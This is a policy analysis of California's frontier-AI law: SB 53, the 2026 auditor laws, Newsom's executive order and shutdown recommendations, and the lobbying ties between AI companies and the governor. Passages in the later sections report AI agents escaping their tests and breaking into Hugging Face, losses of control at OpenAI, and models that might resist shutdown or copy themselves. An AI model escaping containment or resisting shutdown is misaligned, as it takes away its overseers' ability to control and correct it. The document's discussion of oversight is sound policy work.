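Under *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no minimum training cost. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company can qualify.

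**Safety frameworks.** A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including security for unreleased models, the use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's controls. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards but must then comply with them. It can weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

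Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

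Large developers must also assess the risks of models they use internally. They send confidential summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

**Incident reports.** Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. If foreign spies stole a frontier model, for example, the theft would not count unless it led to death or injury.

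SB 53 bars developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed a problem while training a model might not qualify. The general whistleblower protection in California's Labor Code would still cover that engineer for reporting suspected lawbreaking, but not for reporting a danger that broke no law.

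Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then meet its state reporting duty by following the federal standard, even if that standard doesn't require it to report to California. A developer that opts in and then breaks the federal standard violates SB 53, so California could enforce a federal guideline that is otherwise voluntary. The option covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports.

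SB 53 also revived SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford. A 14-member group of academics, labor representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts would design the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and report by 1 January 2027. This part takes effect only if the Legislature funds it, and the money would cover planning the cluster, not buying the computers.

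### Comparing the two bills

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | 10^26 operations |
| Who has the most duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal standard of reasonable care | Developer sets the standard and must follow it |
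| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not banned |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
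| Whistleblower protection | Employees, including some contractors and advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None with power over developers |

Amendments weakened SB 53 as it moved through the Legislature. One draft required annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Another draft let the attorney general write rules on the bill's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final bill included neither provision. A later California Legislature analysis lists further cuts, including a reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower rules. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law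 Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to industry lobbying.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, and the Senate approved the final version by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Those margins gave the bill no more protection from a veto than SB 1047 had, so the Legislature had not forced Newsom to sign it.

SB 53 met only some of the objections in Newsom's veto message. It followed the advice of his own working group and replaced what he had called "stringent standards" with disclosure requirements. But it kept the size threshold and did nothing about small models. Newsom had also called adaptability "critical", and SB 1047 was arguably more adaptable. It required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year by regulation, while under SB 53 the Department of Technology can recommend changes but only the Legislature can make them.

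SB 53 was also easier to sign because the industry was less united against it. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, and OpenAI had written to Newsom the previous month asking him to align state rules with federal and international ones. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

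### The first year under SB 53

Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, just before the law took effect. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed a similar bill. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI designed the framework to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It also reports that only a handful of models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by mid-2026, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

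The state was slower to prepare. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, in early 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system, and its website listed contact details for submitting reports in the meantime.

The public cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized totals, in annual reports that begin in 2027. A low total will be weak evidence of safety, because many losses of control, including some that OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Bonta, may fall outside SB 53's definition of an incident.

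The first annual reports will fall to Becerra's administration. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the thresholds are due by 1 January.

### Needless or too weak?

Some in the technology industry thought California should not have passed SB 53. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at the venture capital firm a16z, objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. He warned that this could squeeze out startups and entrench the largest companies. That is unlikely under SB 53 itself, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and most startups never train a model anywhere near the computing threshold. It would be more likely if later laws built on SB 53 and lowered those thresholds.

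The biggest developers were already publishing safety frameworks, which is a better argument that SB 53 is needless. The Legislature acknowledged this in the law's findings but said that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. The law also lets the attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its published framework, whereas a voluntary promise carries no penalty.

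Critics who find SB 53 too weak question how the state would discover violations. ARI argued that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, leaving the attorney general to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. Bonta's dispute with OpenAI supports this criticism, since he has had to use a subpoena and then a lawsuit to seek evidence. The whistleblower rules may not help much either, because late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

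Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence for stronger laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that regulating too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They still want California to get more information about serious incidents and build up independent testing. Several of them helped write the 2025 working group report, and Cuéllar, who worked on both, has since joined Anthropic, so they are not detached judges of the law. Their case for patience depends on the state receiving useful evidence, and SB 53's narrow definition of an incident limits how much it will get.

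The lack of an audit requirement is the hardest omission to defend. Illinois's own frontier AI law, passed in 2026, requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed the Illinois bill.

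## What did California add in 2026, and will it outlast Newsom?

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate auditors but don't require AI developers to hire one. Nine days later he ordered state agencies to carry them out early, and in November his administration recommended much stronger rules, including giving the state power to shut down dangerous models. The two laws will stay in force after he leaves office on 4 January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, can cancel the early deadlines, and almost all of the recommendations would need new laws to take effect.

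### The auditor registry

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a registry of AI auditors at the Government Operations Agency. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. According to Mondaq, a covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic was following the safety framework it published under SB 53 would probably have to register. A laboratory that measured how well a model could hack into computers might not, because no California law limits that ability.

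Auditors must tell the agency which laws they audit against, list their accreditations and submit an operating procedure that refers to recognized technical standards. They must keep audit reports for at least ten years. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably seem likely to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. A safety manager who left OpenAI could therefore audit her old team just over a year later.

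Each audit report must describe the audit's limits, any failings and how to fix them, and whether the company followed its own internal safety standards. The last item could help the attorney general enforce SB 53, because an auditor's finding that a developer had broken its own framework would give him much of the evidence he needs for a case.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, its representative argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards for judging auditors, so a registry would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could build the same confidence in AI. That comparison makes AB 1405 look stronger than it is, because accountants audit against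 detailed rules that took decades to develop. The Chamber was right that registration alone is little evidence of an auditor's competence.

### Independent verification organizations

SB 813 addresses that problem with a second, voluntary credential. An auditor that wants to become an independent verification organization (IVO) must show the Government Operations Agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. The agency can suspend or end the status. It must also convene working groups to identify AI safety standards, according to a press release from the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney.

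IVOs must report each year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods, their governance and any funding that affects their independence. An IVO's first report is due no sooner than 12 months after it gets its credential, so none is likely before mid-2028. Developers can reuse earlier audits done under similar frameworks, but only after someone checks what those audits left out.

SB 813 gives developers one legal reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues a company over harm that its AI model caused, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A jury deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care could count the audit in the company's favor and still find against it. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version of the bill that included a legal presumption that could have protected developers when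 someone sued over a certified model.

The benefit is modest, because a company could probably have pointed to an outside audit in its defense anyway. An audit could also hurt the developer. If the auditor found a weakness and the company didn't fix it, a plaintiff could use the report to show that the company knew. A cautious developer might decide that it is safer not to request an audit, and neither law requires one. Illinois does require audits of large frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

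### The September order

Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 after several AI agents escaped their tests, including those that broke into Hugging Face. AB 1405 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, according to CalMatters' bill database, but the order moves that deadline up to 2027. Mondaq gives the new deadline as both 1 May and 1 December 2027. The later date fits better with Mondaq's statement that the order brought deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must also publish the criteria for becoming an IVO by 1 May 2027.

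The order could not make auditors register sooner, because the statute sets 2029 as the start of the ban on unregistered audits. An auditor could join the registry in late 2027 but would not have to for another year.

Newsom also convened four outside experts to advise on stronger rules:

- Jason Goldman, who worked on products at Google and Twitter in their early years and later became the White House's first chief digital officer
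- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies legal and technical systems for governing AI
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the US AI Safety Institute

Hadfield had argued for years that governments should license private regulators to oversee AI, so the panel was likely to favor the IVO model.

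The order asked for advice on placing IVO staff inside frontier companies and having IVOs verify the documents that companies publish under SB 53. It also asked about a government-verified kill switch and wider incident reporting that would cover any loss of control over a model.

### The November recommendations

The Government Operations Agency answered with an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November. It covers only catastrophic risk and, according to CalMatters, does not explore automated discrimination, job losses or chatbots' effects on children. Its coauthors argue, however, that a body of credentialed auditors would make those harms easier to test for too.

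| Recommendation | Law as of December 2026 | Can the governor order it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| State sets baseline safety standards | Each large developer sets its own | Probably only for companies that sell to the state |
| Independent testing from training to release | Voluntary | Probably only for companies that sell to the state |
| State licenses auditors | Registration from 2029, plus the voluntary IVO credential | In part, through the criteria for IVOs |
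| Companies report critical incidents within 48 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
| State can order an emergency shutdown | Attorney general must ask a judge | No, except perhaps in a declared emergency |
| State can cap automated AI research | No limit | No |

### Standards and testing

The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), promises standards for "all AI developers". Other accounts of the report describe a narrower scope. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a story from the Anadolu news agency, says the standards would apply to major developers of advanced models. The narrower version is more plausible, since a small company building a customer-service chatbot poses little catastrophic risk.

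A binding standard for private companies needs a statute, but the governor could still set conditions on state contracts. California already requires AI vendors seeking those contracts to address bias and harmful content, and its agencies use Anthropic's Claude. Newsom or Becerra could add safety testing to the requirements, but a company could avoid them by giving up its state business, which is tiny compared with its other sales.

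Eight House Democrats objected to SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the science of testing models for extreme risks was too immature to support legal duties. That is still a serious objection to any rule requiring a model to score below some level of danger. It is weaker against rules on how companies secure, contain and monitor their models during tests, which is where OpenAI failed in July. The agency also proposed drawing on national and international standards, so California would not have to write its own from scratch.

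Independent evaluators would then check each large developer against the standards at every stage. Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan and hosts a podcast for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to give the evaluators access to their staff and records. The evaluators would give the state their unredacted findings. Each company would have to prove that it was complying. If it could not, a court could require that proof before the company continued development.

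The main practical objection, which Wiblin acknowledges, is that there are too few qualified evaluators. If developers need an evaluator's approval to continue, the shortage could delay safe training runs. Lawmakers could phase in the requirement, as a draft of SB 53 would have done by delaying audits until 2030. But the plan's supporters expect the most dangerous systems well before then, so a long delay would defeat its purpose. Illinois's audit requirement should help by giving evaluators paying customers before California acts.

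### Who chooses the auditor?

The report proposes turning the IVO credential into a license that the state could revoke if an auditor lost its independence or expertise. The agency can already do much of this for organizations that volunteer. Only the Legislature can make the license a condition of auditing a frontier developer, or require a developer to use a licensed auditor.

Companies normally pick and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to go easy on them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies would keep working with them. The agency therefore suggested that California consider having state officials assign auditors. Developers could object that this would give strangers access to their most valuable secrets.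 Confidentiality rules and the threat of losing a license would reduce the risk of leaks but not eliminate it.

The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors. It would fund CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster for researchers. The surcharge would probably need a two-thirds vote in each house, because California law treats most charges as taxes if they fund something other than a service to the payer or the payer's regulation. It would also make audits more expensive, which is a drawback while they remain voluntary.

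### Faster incident reports

SB 53 sets the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, so the governor cannot shorten it. He could invite companies to report sooner, but the attorney general could not punish those that declined. The report's proposal would cut the deadline to 48 hours and keep a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic danger, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

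Developers could fairly complain that 48 hours gives them little time to work out why a model misbehaved, so early reports would be incomplete or wrong. The state could address this by accepting a brief first notice and a full account later. SB 1047, which reached Newsom's desk in 2024, would have allowed 72 hours, so the proposal is only slightly stricter.

The deadline matters less than the definition of an incident. Under the report's proposal, Wiblin says, a company would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. That would cover many of the losses of control that OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Rob Bonta. But a developer can only report incidents it notices. If, as Bonta alleges, OpenAI did not know of the Hugging Face attack until the victim called, a shorter deadline would not have helped.

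The report's proposals would also extend whistleblower protection to former employees and contractors, whom lawmakers cut from SB 53. This change would need a new statute too.

### Emergency shutdowns

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The November report goes further, because the state itself could order a shutdown.

Every large developer would first have to write a shutdown plan and have an independent evaluator test it. The plan would cover stopping a training run, disabling AI agents and cutting off access, with the help of the cloud companies whose computers run the models. The evaluator would check whether a model could resist being switched off or copy itself to other servers.

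The developer would have first responsibility for containing a problem. State officials could step in if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control, and if the company could not or would not act. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate. An order would take effect at once and stay in force during a legal challenge unless a judge paused it.

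The governor cannot create this power by executive order. The state's quickest option today is for the attorney general to ask a judge for a temporary order under the Unfair Competition Law or public nuisance law. A judge can act within a day or so, but the attorney general has to persuade the judge first. The governor might also proclaim an emergency and rely on the California Emergency Services Act. Using that act to switch off an AI model would be untested, and the company would almost certainly sue.

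The strongest legal objection is that a shutdown order could violate due process by taking a product away from millions of users and costing its maker a fortune before a judge had heard the company's side. The US Supreme Court has accepted such orders in other industries. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately halt mining operations that endangered the public, because the law set clear standards and gave mine owners prompt review afterward. A California law with similar safeguards would have a good chance of surviving a due process challenge. But lawmakers would have to define "loss of control" more precisely than inspectors define an unsafe mine, because a vague definition would help the company's case.

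A governor could also misuse the power against a company he disliked. The evidence standard and court review guard against that, and a law could also require an independent evaluator to confirm the danger.

A shutdown order would work on ChatGPT or Claude, which run on computers that their makers own or rent, but hardly at all on freely copyable models that people have already downloaded. According to Al Bayan, the report concedes that models on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

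### Limits on AI that builds AI

The most ambitious recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

This is a standby power, although Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, called it a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AI Special Session, a campaign group, quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The group wants lawmakers to impose one now because it may be too late once the danger is clear. Under the agency's approach, the state would have the advantage of collecting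 figures before setting a limit. No one outside the companies now knows what share of computing power a cap should allow, and a badly chosen number could stop AI systems from doing useful safety research.

Enforcement would be difficult too. A company could relabel AI research as product testing, so Wiblin argues that the law would need a definition companies could not get around. A company could also move the work out of state. Wiblin doubts that a developer could relocate its researchers within months, but automated research needs fewer of them, and much of the computing already happens in data centers outside California. The quarterly reports would be easier to defend and would still give California information it cannot get now.

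### What Becerra inherits

Becerra could not repeal SB 813, AB 1405 or SB 53 without the Legislature, and he has shown no interest in doing so. But he can revoke Executive Order N-9-26 on his first day, which would restore AB 1405's 2029 deadline for the registry. The expert group has finished its work, and its recommendations do not bind him.

The next governor is more likely to miss the order's deadlines than to cancel them. He will choose the secretary of the Government Operations Agency, a post Nick Maduros now holds, and the agency will have less than four months after the inauguration to publish the IVO criteria. A new secretary who spent the spring hiring staff could easily be late. Outsiders have little means of forcing an agency to meet an executive order's deadline if the governor no longer cares about it.

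Becerra's public position has moved toward Newsom's. On 21 September, three days after Newsom signed the order, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that Becerra and his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, agreed AI safety was important but would not commit to what Newsom had laid out. In November, after winning the election, Becerra called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on" and said companies "do not get to grade their own safety". He promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

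The change is smaller than it looks. In September the recommendations did not exist, and a candidate had good reason not to endorse whatever a panel might propose. Becerra's November statement commits him on four subjects, but it does not say how strict the rules should be and leaves out the cap on AI that builds AI. Wiblin, who cares most about the cap, worries that lawmakers will drop it. Becerra has not rejected it, but a governor who wanted a quick law would have good reason to leave out the most contested part.

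Becerra supported funding CalCompute during the campaign, and the plan for it is due on 1 January 2027, three days before he takes office. The state constitution requires him to propose a budget by 10 January, less than a week into his term. Even a strong safety law would do little without staff to license auditors and review incident reports. The Legislature will decide the final budget, but Becerra's proposal will show whether he wants to pay for those staff and for CalCompute.

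### How soon could a new law take effect?

The new Legislature, which first meets on 7 December, has no unfinished bills to work from. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He did not name them, but Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, pointed to two senators with relevant plans. Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, so someone else will have to lead the new bills.

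Newsom wanted a special session before he left office and said that a law passed in one would take effect immediately. It would do so only if it had an urgency clause, which needs the votes of two-thirds of each house. Under Article IV, Section 8 of the state constitution, other laws from a special session take effect on the 91st day after the session ends.

| Route | Votes needed (Assembly, Senate) | When the law takes effect |
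|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill in 2027 | 41, 21 | 1 January 2028 |
| Urgency bill | 54, 27 | When the governor signs it |
| Special session | 41, 21 | 91st day after the session ends |
| Bill attached to the budget | 41, 21 | When the governor signs it |

Democrats have enough seats to pass an urgency bill but may not have enough votes for a strong one. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 won the 54 Assembly votes it would have needed as an urgency bill. The summer's attacks may have changed some members' minds. According to Wiblin, the Assembly speaker has said AI safety will be a top priority.

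A special session avoids the two-thirds problem. If Becerra called one on his first day and lawmakers finished by the end of February, the law would take effect on 30 May 2027. If Newsom had held one that ended on New Year's Eve, its laws would have taken effect on 1 April. If he acted at once, Becerra could therefore limit the delay to about two months, rather than the five or six Newsom predicted. Legislative expert Chris Micheli told CapRadio, in an interview published by KALW, that lawmakers would probably defer to the new governor on whether to hurry. Becerra's spokesperson did not immediately respond when CalMatters asked about a special session.

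The budget is the least visible route. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists it among the ways to get a law into force quickly. Lawmakers must pass a budget by 15 June and usually pass a set of related bills with it by simple majority. These bills must contain spending and relate to the budget. A bill that funded an AI safety office and set out its powers might qualify, but a company could challenge a shutdown power passed this way as too loosely related to the budget.

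Newsom's remaining tool is the executive order he planned for the week of 7 December, which would prepare agencies for the four drafted bills before the Legislature votes on them. When a reporter asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, he said he was doing his job and "there's no time to waste". Becerra could revoke the order within a month, but his administration could still use any standards or job descriptions that staff had drafted by then.

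## Which people and channels connect AI companies to the governor?

AI companies reach Gavin Newsom through former aides, consultants, lobbyists, direct calls, donations, party meetings and state partnerships. OpenAI has hired the most people who once worked for him. Anthropic has fewer such people, but its chief executive had a scheduled call with Newsom in June 2025, and state agencies use its software. These connections are evidence that the companies can make their case directly to the governor or his staff, but it is harder to show that they change what the governor or his staff do.

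### Former staff

Ann O'Leary, Newsom's first chief of staff, left around the end of 2020 and joined the law firm Jenner & Block, where she defended OpenAI's restructuring in a letter to Attorney General Rob Bonta. In January 2026 she became OpenAI's vice president of global policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). The post was new, and she had previously worked in the White House, Congress and San Francisco's City Hall, according to Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026).

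California's revolving-door law did not bar O'Leary from writing to Bonta. For one year after leaving, senior state officials may not take pay to lobby their old agency, and governor's aides may not take pay to lobby any agency the governor controls. Former officials may never take paid work on a lawsuit, contract or investigation they handled in office. O'Leary had been gone for more than four years when she wrote to Bonta, and OpenAI's plan to restructure did not exist when she worked for Newsom.

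The one-year ban covers only contact with officials on an employer's behalf, so a former aide can immediately tell a new employer whom to call and what the governor cares about.

Meta's director of California public policy, Mona Pasquil Rogers, is a former Newsom adviser, according to *Dem Governors Gathered With AI Lobbyists Ahead of Trump Preemption EO* (Moore and Shaw, 2025), an article in the investigative outlet Sludge.

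Anthropic's nearest equivalent is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group on frontier AI. In 2026 the company made him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its relations with the US government, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. The group had finished its work more than a year earlier, and he was an outside expert, not one of Newsom's political aides. He brings Anthropic close knowledge of the thinking behind SB 53.

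### Consultants, and the Kinney dispute

In August 2025 Politico reported that OpenAI had recruited veteran Democrats to help with its restructuring and its dealings with California politicians. A blog post that repeats a summary of the story, Awesome Capital's *Sam Altman Quietly Taps Top Democrat Operatives To Help ChatGPT Plot For-Profit* (2025), names several people with ties to Newsom:

- Peter Ragone, who worked with Newsom when he was mayor of San Francisco and has informally advised him as governor
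- Brian Brokaw and Dan Newman, political consultants who have worked for Newsom and also have ties to Bonta
- Laphonza Butler, a former union leader whom Newsom appointed to the US Senate after Dianne Feinstein died
- Daniel Zingale, a former Newsom adviser who sat on a commission advising OpenAI about its nonprofit, but was not an employee

This evidence is secondhand, and the post gives few details of what each person did for OpenAI or for how long. It is much weaker than the announcements of O'Leary's job.

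The recruits worked with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane handled scandals in Bill Clinton's White House and later helped Airbnb fight local housing rules, according to Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. He does not appear to have worked for Newsom. Ragone, Lehane's ally since the 1990s, has the personal history with the governor that Lehane lacks.

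California's rules for such advisers date from a dispute over another friend of Newsom's, Jason Kinney. Kinney had advised Newsom for years and helped write his 2019 inaugural speech. Three weeks after the inauguration, Kinney registered as a lobbyist for his new firm, Axiom Advisors, which reported $10.9 million in lobbying income by the end of September 2020. Its clients included Netflix, which wanted a change to a tax credit, and a group of creditors of the bankrupt utility PG&E. In November 2020, Newsom attended Kinney's birthday dinner at the French Laundry, a Napa Valley restaurant, while telling Californians to avoid gatherings because of the pandemic.

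The dinner drew attention to Kinney's roles as both an adviser to the governor and a lobbyist of his administration. State law did not expressly bar anyone from doing both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions*. Kinney's spokeswoman said he kept the roles separate and did not use his position to help clients.

On 11 December 2020 the governor's office barred paid advisers to Newsom, his campaigns or the state Democratic Party from lobbying the administration. O'Leary, who was about to leave her post, announced the policy.

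The policy has a large gap because it does not cover unpaid advice, and some of Kinney's advice to Newsom was unpaid. An informal adviser such as Ragone could work for an AI company without breaking the policy. It is also an office policy, not a statute, so it will bind Becerra's advisers only if he adopts it.

### Registered lobbyists

An outside lobbyist must register after earning $2,000 in a month for direct contact with state officials about legislation or regulations. An employee must register if such contact takes up at least a third of their paid time in a month. Urging the governor to sign or veto a bill counts as direct contact. Registered lobbyists may not donate to officials they lobby, but the companies that pay them may.

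Every quarter, companies report how much they spent on lobbying and which bills and agencies they lobbied, but they do not have to list each meeting. A chief executive who calls the governor twice a year does not have to register as a lobbyist, so the most valuable kind of access can be missing from these reports.

The table shows how much each company spent on lobbying state officials. The figures come from a CalMatters analysis that Piedmont Exedra published as *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

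| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Less than in 2025 | At least $4.6 million |
| Google | $10 million | More than $3.5 million |
| Anthropic | None reported | More than $200,000 |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | More than $155,000 |

These sums cover the Legislature and state agencies as well as the governor. Google spent heavily in 2024 to defeat AI rules and a bill to fund journalism. In the third quarter of that year, when the Legislature sent SB 1047 to Newsom, Google reported lobbying both the governor's office and lawmakers but did not report how much it spent on each, according to LAist.

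OpenAI's figure understates its political effort because lawyers who negotiate with the attorney general over a restructuring and consultants who meet community groups are not lobbying in the legal sense. Anthropic reported more than OpenAI in 2025 and has continued to build its team, advertising for someone to manage its dealings with governors' offices, attorneys general and legislatures across the western states.

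### Calls and calendars

Newsom's official calendars are the best public record of whom he meets. His office used to release them routinely, but by September 2025 it had released none for that year, despite monthly requests from CalMatters (2025). Bay Area News Group eventually obtained the calendars for January to July 2025 through a public records request.

They list a call in June with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Varian's *How corporate leaders and donors shaped Newsom's biggest policy pivots* presents the call as coming before Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. But Wiener did not add the main transparency rules to the bill until July.

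In June, Newsom and Amodei could also have discussed the working group's report, which came out that month, or the ban on state AI laws that Congress was debating. The Senate struck out the ban on 1 July. Anthropic did not answer questions about the conversation.

The calendars have large gaps:

- They stop in July, two months before Newsom signed SB 53. His office said it would provide the rest when they were ready.
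- They list only formal, planned meetings, and his office would not confirm that each one took place.
- His office blacked out some entries under a legal exemption for internal deliberations.
- They leave out campaign travel, including a June trip to South Carolina, an early presidential primary state.

Newsom's calendars also leave out most of what his staff do. Varian cited a Politico report that Newsom's aides had talked to technology companies with concerns about SB 53. Lehane wrote directly to Newsom that August to ask for changes in the state's approach to AI. A company could therefore have had plenty of access without appearing in the calendars.

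Some prominent advocacy groups do not appear. Consumer Watchdog, which had campaigned for a cap on oil refiners' profits, is absent, while the head of the oil company Phillips 66 had a scheduled 15-minute call days before the administration shelved the cap. The Sierra Club is also absent, although another environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had a meeting in May. Consumer Watchdog, which has an interest in this story, republished it on its website. Varian did not name any AI safety or child safety group among those Newsom met.

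Newsom's office said he meets a broad range of stakeholders "to better inform his understanding of issues facing California". His calendars partly support this, since they list national unions, philanthropists and President Trump as well as companies. The office would not discuss specific conversations, so outsiders cannot tell what each visitor got from the meeting.

Newsom's staff have less protection from public scrutiny than his office has claimed. A watchdog group requested 2021 calendar entries recording meetings between his former energy adviser, Alice Reynolds, and utilities, energy unions and the state's utility regulator. Newsom argued that the deliberative process exemption covered the entries, but he lost in the trial court and on appeal, according to Law Commentary's *Gov. Newsom Can’t Shield Calendar of His Former Energy Advisor*. The appeal opinion, on the California Courts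 website, concerned a narrow request covering ten named organizations over one year. A journalist could make a similarly narrow request for entries recording the governor's technology advisers' meetings with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Donations

Public reporting has not identified a gift from an AI developer to Newsom's own committees, though AI executives may have donated in their own names. His main federal committee, Campaign for Democracy, began 2025 with $6.1 million and ended with about $7.7 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom’s PAC takes cash from firm promising to win state contracts*. The article examined two donors, a government affairs firm and its managing partner, who gave $50,000 each.

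The companies have given more visibly to the California Democratic Party. Meta gave it $150,000 in August 2025, and up to $5,900 each to 20 state legislators from both parties. In 2026 Anthropic gave the party $801,000 and $49,000, according to California Political Review's *Gavin Newsom to Take Action on AI ‘Safety’ Before Leaving Office* (2026). The site is hostile to Newsom, but its figures come from a post by Rob Pyers, who tracks California campaign money, about a report the party filed with the state.

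The smaller gift equals the most a donor can give a party each year to support state candidates. The larger one was presumably for other party work, such as voter registration, for which donors can give any amount. Newsom was not on the ballot in 2026, so the money was more useful to Becerra and to Democrats in the Legislature than to him.

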